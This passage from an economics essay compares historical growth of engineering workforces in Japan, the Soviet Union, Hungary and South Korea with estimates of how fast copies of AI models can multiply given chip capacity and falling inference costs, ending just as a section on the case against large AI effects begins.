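The share of engineers who teach is hard to hold steady, because success in industry makes teachers more expensive. *The Quantity and Quality of Teachers* (2009), a theoretical paper, models this effect. In the model, teachers come from the same pool of graduates that firms want, and growth keeps improving what firms can offer.

Japan's universities faced this problem and mostly solved it. Hiraiwa and colleagues followed the first forty classes of engineers to graduate from Tokyo, from 1879 to 1918. They matched the graduates to yearly lists of university staff and an alumni directory that gave each person's workplace. Tokyo ranked its graduates by academic results, so the researchers could see where the best students went. For 258 of the 301 who came top of their class, they worked out incomes between 1902 and 1933 from the income tax printed in a yearly *Who's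 Who*.

Many professors left in the early years, and an average of 16% of the engineering staff quit each year between 1886 and 1899. Fujioka Ichisuke, the top graduate in electrical engineering, became an assistant professor in 1886 but soon left, and went on to found one of the companies that became Toshiba. The country kept his skills but had one fewer teacher to train new engineers.

By 1914–20 fewer than 5% of professors quit each year, even though the gap between private and university pay had widened. Universities employed only about 7% of all engineering graduates but 25–30% of the top-ranked ones. The government raised professors' salaries, but not fast enough to keep up with industry.

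Hiraiwa and colleagues argue that the professors made their job better. They gained influence over appointments, and the government wrote faculty assemblies into law in 1893. The share of engineering staff doing research abroad rose from under 5% before 1900 to 11% in 1900–13, which left fewer to teach in the short run. Young professors were usually promoted when they returned. From the mid-1910s, the professors also founded research institutes where some of them could work with little or no teaching.

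One of these institutes, Tokyo's Institute of Aeronautics, provides a test. It grew out of a commission set up in 1916 and recruited its engineers mainly from mechanical engineering and naval architecture. Until 1915, graduates of those two departments were about as likely to be on Tokyo's engineering staff as graduates of the others. After that, they became clearly more likely to join, and professors from the two departments were more likely to stay. The earnings of the two departments' graduates didn't rise relative to those of other graduates, and there was no such change in staffing at Japan's other three imperial universities.

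This is good evidence that the institute mattered, though the result on joining is weaker. The institute employed 62 engineering professors between 1918 and 1939, so some graduates may have joined because there were more posts to fill. The number of posts is a less likely explanation for the result on staying.

Hiraiwa and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if academic work had offered nothing beyond its pay. Only 60% of the top graduates who were professors in 1933 would still have been in universities. They also estimated how much extra a firm had to pay to make up for the appeal of a professorship:

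| Year of graduation | Extra pay |
|---|---|
| 1890 | 15% |
| 1900 | 30% |
| 1910 | 44% |

The 40% loss is probably near the upper end of the plausible range. The simulation also removes early honours winners' stronger liking for academic work, which no reform created. It uses the version of the model in which the appeal of academic work no longer rises by a statistically significant amount from one class to the next. And it holds private pay fixed, which Hiraiwa and colleagues say may overstate the loss.

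If two in five teachers left and nobody replaced them, the share teaching in our example would drop from 5% to 3%, and growth would fall from 12% to 8%. In practice, the universities would have hired lower-ranked graduates, so Japan would more likely have lost quality than numbers.

### The years after graduation

A new graduate counts as one engineer in the statistics but usually can't yet do an experienced engineer's work. US job requirements give a rough measure of the gap. In 2022, architecture and engineering jobs that required earlier experience required an average of 1,378 days, or nearly four years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The average job required 1,021 days of prior work experience in 2022* (2023). Training after hiring took only 81 hours. In 2025, about 57% of workers in these fields held jobs that required experience, according to the bureau. These figures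 describe job requirements, including those for senior jobs, so they don't show when a typical graduate becomes fully productive.

We have direct measurements of how quickly manual workers learned. *Piece rates and learning* (Leunig 2003) uses more than 14,000 weekly pay records from a cotton mill in Holyoke, Massachusetts, between 1903 and 1912. The mill paid its ring spinners by output, so their pay measures how much they produced. New spinners earned about 9 cents an hour, which rose to about 12 cents over their first two years and then levelled off.

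The average could also rise if the slow spinners quit and only the quick ones remained. To rule this out, Leunig grouped the workers by how long they eventually stayed and followed each group only over weeks when none of its members had left. Every group improved, and the spinners who stayed longest had not started faster than the rest.

If the improvement was steady, a new spinner lost only about a quarter of a year's output while becoming fully productive. The mill reduced the expense further by giving beginners fewer machines, so that two beginners could replace one experienced spinner at the same cost.

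The loss is bigger when people keep moving. In *Training and Jobs Across the Career*, Frazis and Loewenstein (2017) used a survey of Americans who were aged 14 to 21 in 1979 and found that training falls steeply the longer someone has been in a position. Time with the employer mattered little after accounting for time in the position. A fast-growing industry is always moving people into new positions, so its staff keep returning to the stage when training is heaviest. Firms may also do better with workers who stay than with workers who learn quickly. In *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers*, Bessen (2003) found that when the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, gave each weaver more looms in 1842, literate weavers learned the new work faster but local ones stayed longer. The mills increasingly hired local people, including some who couldn't read.

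Fast growth also makes a workforce inexperienced, however good its schools are. If engineers leave at the same rate at every level of experience, a profession growing by 12% a year has 46% of its members in their first four years of work, compared with 18% at 2% growth. At the end of 1932, about four in five engineering-technical workers in Soviet industry had joined within the previous four years.

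The last row of the teacher table follows from the same problem. If only engineers with four years of practice can teach, and one in twenty of those does, the wait between one generation of teachers and the next doubles to eight years and growth drops to about 8%. Japan at first mostly hired professors without this practice. Only about 30% of the professors hired before 1908 had worked elsewhere first. Between 1908 and 1920, when the country could more easily wait, almost 70% of those hired had done so.

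### How many school leavers were ready?

Planners tend to assume that if they build colleges and find teachers, students will come. Timar, in *Interrelation Between Manpower Needs and Planning the Development of the Educational System*, a paper for a 1962 conference, argued that the number of young people who are both willing and able to study sets an upper limit. Hungary's twenty-year plan shows how to calculate it:

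1. Start with the children who begin school each year, about 150,000–160,000 in Hungary.
2. Take off those who drop out, and multiply by the share of the rest who go on to secondary school.
3. Do the same for secondary school and for college.

At the rates of 1958–61, at most 45,000 Hungarian children from each year group would finish secondary school and 8,000 would get a degree. The plan needed about 34,000 graduates a year from 1975, including technicians, who by then were to study at colleges. Timar estimated that this would take nearly 40,000 new students a year, which allows for about 15% dropping out. But 26–28% had dropped out in the late 1950s, and at that rate Hungary would have needed about 46,000 new students a year, more than the number finishing secondary school.

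That was for a fairly modest target. The number of graduates would grow 4% a year, from 150,000 to 330,000 in twenty years, and the number of technicians would grow 7.9% a year, from 55,000 to 250,000.

Lowering the entry standard would have brought in more students, but school results suggest that many of them would have struggled. Nearly 90% of pupils who left primary school in 1960 with one of the two highest grades went on to secondary school, compared with fewer than 1% of those with the lowest passing grade. These figures partly reflect the schools' own decisions about whom to admit.

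When Timar was writing, though, Hungary had too few university places. Over the previous three years, nearly 50% more applicants had met the entrance requirements than the universities could take. A shortage of school leavers comes later, once higher education takes a large share of each year group. Meiji Japan, with a few dozen engineering graduates a year, was far from such a shortage. The Soviet Union met this shortage early in its worker training, because so many of the adults it sent on courses hadn't finished primary school.

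### Money, jobs and machines

Students cost more than teachers because there are so many of them. In our example, a country whose engineering workforce grows by 12% a year has about 79 engineering students for every 100 engineers. Somebody has to feed and house those students for four years, while the economy does without their work. The bill is small when a country has only a few hundred engineers, though even Meiji Japan soon stopped paying it for most of its engineering students.

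A shortage of jobs also limited growth, most visibly in Japan, where early graduates couldn't find posts. The state was the main employer of Tokyo's engineering graduates until 1905–09. Private firms' share then rose from about 40% to 60% by the early 1930s, so for decades the number of posts depended heavily on the government's budget.

Buying machines doesn't immediately create useful work for engineers either. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses French industrialisation to study the common finding that new technology takes years to raise productivity after firms adopt it. One explanation is that firms have to reorganise production around it. A foreign supplier can ship a spinning machine in weeks, but the factory's staff have to work out how to run a mill full of them, and for that they need engineers and foremen who have already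 worked in one.

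## How fast can the number of AI workers grow?

Copies of a given AI model have recently multiplied much faster than any skilled workforce on record. The world's capacity to run them has doubled every five to nine months, depending on the measure, while the Soviet Union needed two years to double its engineers and technicians. Schools and teachers limit how fast a human workforce can grow, while growth in AI copies depends on how quickly companies can build chips, data centres and power supplies, and on how much of that equipment each copy needs.

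### Copying a model and running it

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This takes many chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in *Trends in AI* that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. But the developer pays to train each model only once. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has a trillion weights, which fit in a 500-gigabyte file. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would copy it in about seven minutes.

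A company can also upgrade its AI workers quickly by switching every copy to a better model when one is ready, whereas a country that improves its engineering courses will still have engineers who took the old courses at work forty years later.

Most of the cost of adding AI workers comes from running the trained model, known as inference. The model reads its input, then writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chips go through the model's weights again, along with a store of intermediate results from everything the copy has read so far. Hundreds of copies can share one loaded set of weights, but each needs its own store. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the store for Kimi K2.6 takes about 280 megabytes once a copy has read 8,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, which a long programming job can reach, it would be sixteen times as large.

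### A formula for the number of copies

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{capacity} \times \text{share in use}}{\text{capacity each copy needs}}$$

Capacity is all the computing power a company or country has, and the share in use is the fraction of it that runs working copies. The capacity each copy needs depends on the model and the job.

Say a company has 1,000 units of computing power, uses 60% of it to run copies, and needs half a unit for each. A year later it has twice the computing power:

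| | Capacity | Share in use | Need per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 1,000 | 60% | 0.5 | 1,200 |
| Next year, equally able model with half the need | 2,000 | 60% | 0.25 | 4,800 |
| Next year, newer model with four times the need | 2,000 | 60% | 2 | 600 |

The number of copies quadruples in a year with the more efficient model, a doubling time of six months. It halves with the newer and larger model, even though the company has twice as many chips. A growth rate for AI copies therefore means little unless we know which model is being copied.

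Putting a larger share of chips to use can raise the number of copies only until that share reaches 100%. Going from 60% to 90% gives a one-time increase of 50%. AI companies also need their chips to train new models and run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a lab short of computing power for experiments should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best human researchers.

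A single company can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Those two and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025 (Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*), so they still have room to grow faster than everyone else. To compare AI with a whole country's workforce, we need the world total.

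### How fast is capacity growing?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant, and sales may have dipped before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

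The world's total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. That is faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in sales, partly because sales surged in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate.

Both figures measure arithmetic speed. Epoch AI converts each chip into a number of H100s by comparing how many operations per second the two can do in theory. But when a copy is writing, its chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) therefore introduces an index that includes memory and the links between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, the capacity to run AI agents (copies that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew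 2.6-fold.

The 4.6-fold growth rate covers only one year and is unlikely to last. In Epoch AI's earlier study of Kimi K2.6, memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold. Once memory is fast enough, computing power becomes the limit, so long-run growth depends on whichever of the two grows more slowly. The study concludes that capacity for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

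### How much capacity does each copy need?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of smaller models. Most of the evidence for this comes from prices. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell about 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the fall since 2023 at 47% a quarter, which is about the same rate.

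*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a different set of tests and found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year.

These figures need adjusting before they go into the formula, because some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which the growth in capacity already includes. AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a fall of nearly ninefold a year in the computing power needed for a given score. The same adjustment changes Gundlach and colleagues' range to 3.4- to 6.7-fold. Shrinking profit margins may account for some of the remaining fall.

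Prices across the whole market have fallen far more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and used test scores to adjust for quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Part of the difference is probably that Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest option at each date, while Zhu's index tracks the whole market, where many sellers keep the prices of older models unchanged. Roodman and Bye's figure is closer to the price decline a well-informed buyer could get.

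Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and the number of tokens they use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. Longer reasoning doesn't reduce the number of copies in the formula, because each copy still uses about the same capacity per minute. But each copy finishes fewer tasks a day, so the number of copies can grow much faster than the work they complete.

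Test scores are a weak point in all these estimates. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly price change moved by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the measured fall. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on tests and seem more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size probably can't be capable agents at all, so the computing resources each copy needs can't keep falling at this rate forever.

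Gundlach and colleagues found, however, that the price of running frontier models, the most capable at any given time, rises between threefold and eighteenfold a year. This is the price of completing a whole test, so some of the increase comes from longer reasoning. The rest raises the computing power each copy needs, as in the last row of the company's table.

### How many copies could run?

An older approach estimates the number of AI workers by dividing the available computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which in 2025 could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI could run only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI's own estimate was about 7 million.

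Two individual writers have estimated how many AI workers the world's computing power could support. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives about 6.8 million, treating each digital employee as a model that runs continuously. Milkweed's *Compute as People* gives about 8 million, which would add about 1% to the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

Measuring what copies use on real hardware gives much larger numbers. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens a second Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about two fifths of the world's AI computing power, could have produced with Kimi K2.6 at the end of 2025. It fitted the calculation to 111 test runs on real chips. We can turn the result into copies by assuming that each one writes 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users accept:

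| What each copy has read | Output of all Blackwell chips, tokens a second | Copies at once, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The same chips can run forty times as many copies on short jobs as on long ones. Engineers often have to keep track of a large project, so the bottom row is probably the most relevant to skilled work. Its figure may be too low, because Epoch AI assumed that each request starts from scratch, while a copy partway through a long job can reuse much of what it has already processed.

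The most recent estimate looks ahead to the chips that will exist by the end of 2027. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain the method:

1. Forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that limits how many AI chips the industry can make, from 2025 to 2027.
2. Convert the memory into a number of Nvidia's GB300 chips.
3. Multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

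The result is 33–171 million copies of frontier models. Each runs day and night, or 168 hours a week, which equals the hours of 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. Together, the copies match the hours of about 140–700 million full-time employees.

The choice of model matters most here too. The chips could run 30–60 million copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion of the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The estimate also assumes that every chip runs agents. Elsewhere, Li and Bye assume that 20% of computing power serves paying customers. With that share, the frontier range shrinks to 7–34 million copies, or the hours of 28–144 million full-time workers. These figures count only hours, and in November 2026 none of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's tasks met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

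Customers might not pay for so many copies. At current prices, selling a fifth of the capacity would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year, while the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye therefore see a risk of a glut.

Epoch AI had worried about the opposite in May 2026, because token use was growing roughly tenfold a year, about three times as fast as capacity. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. With Kimi K2.6, that buys about 25 million output tokens, enough to keep eight copies writing around the clock. If all 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used that much, they would need about 115 million copies, far more than the 14 million copies that the Blackwell chips could run on long jobs. Demand like this would keep the share in use high,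 but it is very generous to assume that every one of these engineers would use as much as Apple allows.

### Does the spending match?

Capital spending is a check that doesn't depend on chip counts. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is as much as $740 billion, 1.8 times the 2025 figure.

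If each dollar also buys 49% more computing power than a year earlier, the computing power the four companies buy should grow about 2.7-fold (1.8 × 1.49), close to the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. The comparison is rough because the four companies don't buy all the world's AI chips and spend some of the money on buildings and warehouses, but it makes a large error in the chip count less likely.

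Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extrapolates the largest cloud companies' spending to about $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. If spending only just passes $1 trillion in 2027, it will grow by about 30% that year, and new computing power will grow about 1.9-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

Spending can't grow by 80% a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from $740 billion in 2026 to $7.8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of American GDP. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks already made up 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Epoch AI says that speeding up chip production further would require dramatic economic changes.

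### Chips, data centres and export controls

An AI chip needs a processor, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join them. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor production (Epoch AI). AI companies can still outbid phone makers for processor production, but other buyers have almost no memory or packaging left to give up, so more of either has to come from new plants.

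Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and one of 1.1 gigawatts costs about $35 billion (Epoch AI). Unlike the wait for engineering graduates, this construction time delays growth without reducing its rate, because existing data centres don't have to build the new ones. But companies have to guess demand two years ahead, and a boom can end before the new supply arrives, as happened in Japan, where the engineering course took six years.

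Electricity is a limit mainly because companies want so much of it so soon. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that AI would use 60 gigawatts worldwide by the end of 2027, with the American part equal to about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. The same year, the blog Strange Loop Canon estimated how many AI copies a given amount of electricity could run. If one copy needs a whole chip that draws 500 watts, a gigawatt runs 2 million copies, and 60 gigawatts would run 120 million before any allowance for cooling. A chip can often serve many copies, so the real number may be much higher. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now measures directly how many agents a system can serve per megawatt by replaying real programming sessions.

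Because of export controls, some countries' capacity grows more slowly than the world's. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest American one. Some restricted chips still reach China. From April 2024 to June 2025, servers worth $3.8 billion reached China from Malaysia by China's count, but only $0.6 billion by Malaysia's. Stewart calls this gap consistent with smuggling but not proof of it.

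Export controls restrict chips but not models that anyone can download. In the first half of 2026, these models trailed the best closed models by about four months. Meiji Japan could buy foreign machines but needed decades to train enough people to run them. A country trying to catch up today can download a capable model in minutes but may be unable to buy the chips to run it.

### Robots for the manual trades

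An AI worker can write software or check a design from a data centre, but it needs a robot to weld or fit pipes. The number of AI workers in the manual trades can't exceed the number of robots, however many copies the chips could run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that the physical side of research will advance less than the digital side.

Suppose factories build 50,000 capable robots in the first year and double their output every year. After six years they will have built 3.15 million, about the number of people who worked in South Korean mining and manufacturing in 1979. If the robots work three shifts, they replace the hours of nine or ten million people, less time lost to repairs. The production numbers are invented, and starting from a small base inflates the growth rate.

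To double robot output every year, companies would have to keep building new plants for motors, sensors and robots. Skilled workers would do most of that building at first, and even the fastest national buildups of skilled workers have grown by only about 8–12% a year over ten years or more. Robots could later take over some of the work. Until they do, the growth rate of the human workforce limits the growth of AI labour in the trades much more directly than it limits the growth of AI engineers.

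### AI copies beside the human record

The growth estimates for AI cover one to four years, so the fair comparison is with the fastest human growth over about four years.

| What we count | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, fastest human record over about four years | 20–26% | 3–4 years |
| Engineers and technicians together, the same | 25–40% | 2–3 years |
| Copies of one fixed model, if capacity grows as fast as chip sales since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |
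| The same, at the growth Epoch AI estimates for inference capacity | 240% | 7 months |
| The same, at the growth in capacity for agents over the latest year | 360% | 5–6 months |
| Copies at a fixed level of ability, as models get cheaper to run | 250–2,900% | 2–7 months |

The last row multiplies growth in computing capacity by the gain from each copy needing less computing. The low end is 2.5 times 1.4, where 1.4 is what remains of Zhu's halving of prices after removing the part due to cheaper chips. The high end is 3.4 times 8.7, where 8.7 is Roodman and Bye's figure after the same correction. That means about thirty times as many copies each year, but we should treat this estimate with suspicion because it relies on the cheapest model that passes a test, and any cut in profit margins shows up in it as a gain in efficiency.

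The number of copies of the best available model grows more slowly. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and each year's best model needs twice as much capacity per copy as the last, the number of copies grows by 70% a year. If the capacity needed per copy also grows 3.4-fold, companies get better workers but not more of them. Neither case has a close human parallel, since no country could replace all its engineers each year with more capable ones.

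AI growth figures are also high partly because they started from a small base, and growth in chip sales has slowed from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since. Even if spending on chips stopped rising, each year's money would buy 49% more computing power than the last, provided chips keep improving as they have since 2023. Growth in the total stock would then settle towards 49%, which is above the Soviet Union's four-year record of 40% for engineers and technicians. Over ten years, growth of 49% a year would multiply capacity 54-fold, while Japan's engineers tripled between 1900 and 1910. But chip improvement has come in bursts and was close to zero until the middle of 2024, so a decade at 49% is far from certain.

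## Do more skilled workers bring faster growth, and would more AI copies?

In every catch-up economy, output grew along with the skilled workforce, but that doesn't show that the added workers caused the growth. Expanding factories hire engineers, and a government that opens technical colleges usually builds railways and steelworks in the same years. It is similarly hard to isolate the effect of more AI copies, because AI companies run more copies of their models every month and also buy more chips.

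### Engineers and output in Japanese industry

Uchida compared the number of engineers per 1,000 workers in six Japanese industries with the growth of their output over the next ten years:

| Industry | Engineers per 1,000 workers, 1890 | Growth in output, 1890–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 100 | 10-fold |
| Machinery | 7.3 | 3.8-fold |
| Railways | 6.6 | 7-fold |
| Mining | 0.8 | 2.2-fold |
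| Chemicals and ceramics | 0.5 | 1.7-fold |
| Textiles | 0.3 | 1.7-fold |

Industries with more engineers also grew faster after 1900 and after 1910. Uchida wanted to know whether engineers mattered more for keeping current production running or for choosing new equipment, designing products and preparing the next expansion. If Japanese engineers had mostly kept production running, output per engineer should have held steady or risen. It fell in four of the six industries, and in mining it dropped from about 690,000 yen in 1890 to 380,000 in 1910. Uchida concluded that firms were employing more engineers than current production needed, in order to grow. For textiles and chemicals, Uchida also gives a simpler explanation. Small workshops without engineers made most of the output at first, and their share shrank as modern mills opened.

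A more serious weakness of the comparison between industries is that electricity and railways were new to Japan. A new industry needs many engineers to set it up, and it grows fast because it starts from almost nothing. New industries would therefore have more engineers and faster growth than older ones even if the extra engineers did nothing to speed up that growth.

Following one industry over time avoids some of this, but the link then mostly disappears, remaining clear only in railways and in chemicals and ceramics. Mining tripled its engineers per 1,000 workers between 1890 and 1910, yet its output grew more slowly in the 1910s than in the 1890s. Electricity grew fastest after 1910, when it had about a fifth as many engineers per 1,000 workers as in 1890. Uchida treated all these figures as qualitative because the worker counts come from two different methods and may not cover the same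 workplaces as the output figures.

### Inventions by graduates

Patents let us follow individual engineers. In *Invention by College Graduates in Science and Engineering during Japan's Industrialization*, Yamaguchi, Inoue and colleagues (2022) matched science and engineering graduates of Japan's imperial universities and higher technical schools up to 1920 with about 126,000 patents. They compared employers and addresses to exclude false matches between people with the same name.

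| | 1900 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted to inventors in Japan | 447 | 1,363 |
| Share held by university graduates | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| Share held by higher technical school graduates | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| Patents held by both groups, approximately | 11 | 228 |

Graduates' patents grew by about 16% a year while the number of engineers grew by 11.6% a year, so patents per engineer more than doubled. But people with neither kind of diploma still received five in six patents in 1920, and they account for about three quarters of the increase in patents since 1900.

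Among inventors, graduates averaged more patents, and their inventions were more likely to be important. Up to 1920, university graduates with at least one patent averaged 2.6 patents, graduates of the higher technical schools 2.1, and other inventors 1.6. A later directory of Japan's most important inventions included at least one patent from 2.8% of the university inventors and 0.6% of inventors without a diploma.

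The records also show what share of graduates eventually held a patent, a rare measure of whether rapid expansion lowered their quality. At the Tokyo higher technical school, the share fell only slightly, from 17.8% of the 157 people who graduated before 1890 to 16.3% of the 2,516 who graduated from 1911 to 1920. Across all the higher technical schools, it fell from 17.8% to 10.8%, mostly because the newer schools produced fewer inventors.

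None of this proves that engineering education caused the inventions. The universities chose their students, and some of those students might have invented things anyway. A prefecture with 1% more industrial output also had 0.84% more patents by university graduates, and Yamaguchi and colleagues leave open whether industry attracted the inventors or the inventors built up the industry. Patent counts also leave out much of what engineers do in a catch-up economy, which is to get machines invented abroad working.

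Valencia Caicedo and Maloney, whose counts of engineers in the Americas appeared earlier, came closer to isolating a cause. They used a federal programme that gave American states land to fund colleges, which put engineers in some places for reasons other than local industry. They estimate that an American county with one standard deviation more engineers in 1880 has an income about 16% higher today. That amounts to only about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. The colleges also taught farming and other subjects, so engineers may not account for the whole effect.

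### Growth accounting for South Korea and Taiwan

Economists often measure how much each input contributed to growth with an equation:

$$g_Y = \alpha\, g_K + (1-\alpha)\, g_L + g_A$$

Growth accounting splits the growth of output (Y) into the growth of capital (K) and labour (L), each weighted by its share of national income, and a remainder, the growth of total factor productivity (A). It assumes that employers pay each input what it adds to output.

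The economist Alwyn Young applied this to East Asia in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995). For South Korea outside agriculture, from 1966 to 1990, the result was:

| | Growth a year | Weight | Contribution, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 13.7% | 0.30 | 4.1 |
| Labour, adjusted for education | 6.4% | 0.70 | 4.5 |
| Total factor productivity | | | 1.7 |
| Output | 10.3% | | 10.3 |

South Korea's productivity growth of 1.7% a year was ordinary by the standards of richer countries, and Young's figure for Taiwan was only somewhat higher. Most of South Korea's economic growth came from using more machines and more workers. Rising education added about one percentage point a year to the growth of labour, which after weighting contributed 0.7 points of the 10.3% annual economic growth. By this accounting alone, decades of expanding schools and colleges explain about a fifteenth of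 South Korea's growth.

Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, checked Young's results using wages and returns on capital instead of quantities of labor and capital. If a country adds machines as fast as the official figures imply, the return on each new one should fall. Hsieh's productivity estimate for South Korea was close to Young's, but his estimate for Taiwan was about a percentage point a year higher.

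Richard Nelson and Howard Pack (1999), in *The Asian Miracle and Modern Growth Theory*, objected to the method itself. They argued that firms had to learn to use foreign technology, and that without that learning, more investment would soon have stopped yielding returns. On this view, some of the 4.1 points credited to capital should be credited to the engineers who made the capital useful. The equation can't measure their share, because it credits each input according to what it earned, and an engineer who makes a steelworks possible earns only a salary. So 0.7 points is probably too low an estimate of education's effect, but nobody can calculate the right number from these accounts.

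### What drove Soviet industrial growth?

Soviet industrial output in 1955 was about six times its 1928 level, according to Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman's *Aggregative Growth Trends* (1962), while the number of people in industry had grown 3.6-fold. Nutter and colleagues calculated that without any improvement in output per person, output would have reached only about 60% of its actual 1955 level. They credited the other 40% to labour productivity, but that share includes whatever new machines contributed, because they had no usable figures for capital.

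Other researchers disagreed sharply about how much productivity rose, especially in the years when the Soviet Union was training people fastest:

| Source | Output per worker in 1937 (1928 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Official Soviet index | 258 |
| Galenson, seven industries | 174–177 |
| Hodgman, as published | 155 |
| Nutter and colleagues, all industry | 122 |
| Hodgman, after Nutter and colleagues' correction | 91 |

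Galenson's industries employed less than a fifth of industrial workers and had mostly improved faster than the rest. Donald Hodgman's index compared the 1928 output of large plants with the number of workers in almost all plants, which made output per worker that year look too low. When Nutter and colleagues made the output and worker figures cover the same plants, a 55% rise in output per worker became a 9% fall.

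In Nutter and colleagues' figures, output per person fell by 7% between 1928 and 1933, while industry was taking on engineers, technicians and untrained villagers at record speed. It then rose by 31% in four years. The working day got shorter in the first period, so output per hour did better than output per person, rising by 7%, but it also rose much faster after 1933.

We would expect this if new workers and engineers needed several years to become useful, but also if big new plants needed several years to start up, or if the famine of the early 1930s held production back. The Soviet Union added workers, built plants and went through the famine in the same years, so we can't separate these explanations from its history alone.

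Judging by the historical evidence, engineers probably sped up growth, because the imported machines would have been much less useful without them. But that evidence isn't enough to estimate reliably how much growth a country gets from, say, 10% more engineers.

### The case that AI copies would do more

Growth accounting also helps show why some people expect AI copies to have a much larger effect than new graduates. South Korea's labour grew less than half as fast as its capital, because a country can use its income to buy more machines but not more people. If labour had grown as fast as capital, at 13.7% a year, the same equation would have given output growth of 15.4% instead of 10.3%.

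Tom Davidson (2021) built on this idea in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined "explosive" growth as the world economy growing by at least 30% a year. If AI can do the work of people, higher output pays for more AI workers, who produce more output and more new ideas, and those ideas raise output again. This feedback doesn't occur in richer human societies, because families with higher incomes don't have more children.

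The economist Robin Hanson worked out a version of this in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about computer emulations of human brains. In his scenario, employers would mostly run copies of fewer than a thousand very able people. One emulation would learn a job, and the employer would then make as many copies as the work required. Hanson thought such an economy might double every month or so. Today's models are not emulations, but the argument about copying also applies to them. Carl Shulman made related points in a 2024 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, stressing that cheap AI labour would go into building factories and robots as well as into software.

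Unlike graduates, AI copies need no training time or rest, and every copy can be as able as the best one. When one copy finds a good way to do a job, the company can pass its notes to all the others.

Japan's patent records suggest that a country could gain far more by copying its few best inventors than by training more graduates. Among Japanese university graduates who had invented anything by 1920, half held only one patent, and fewer than 3% had an invention listed in a directory of important inventions.

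### The case that they would do less

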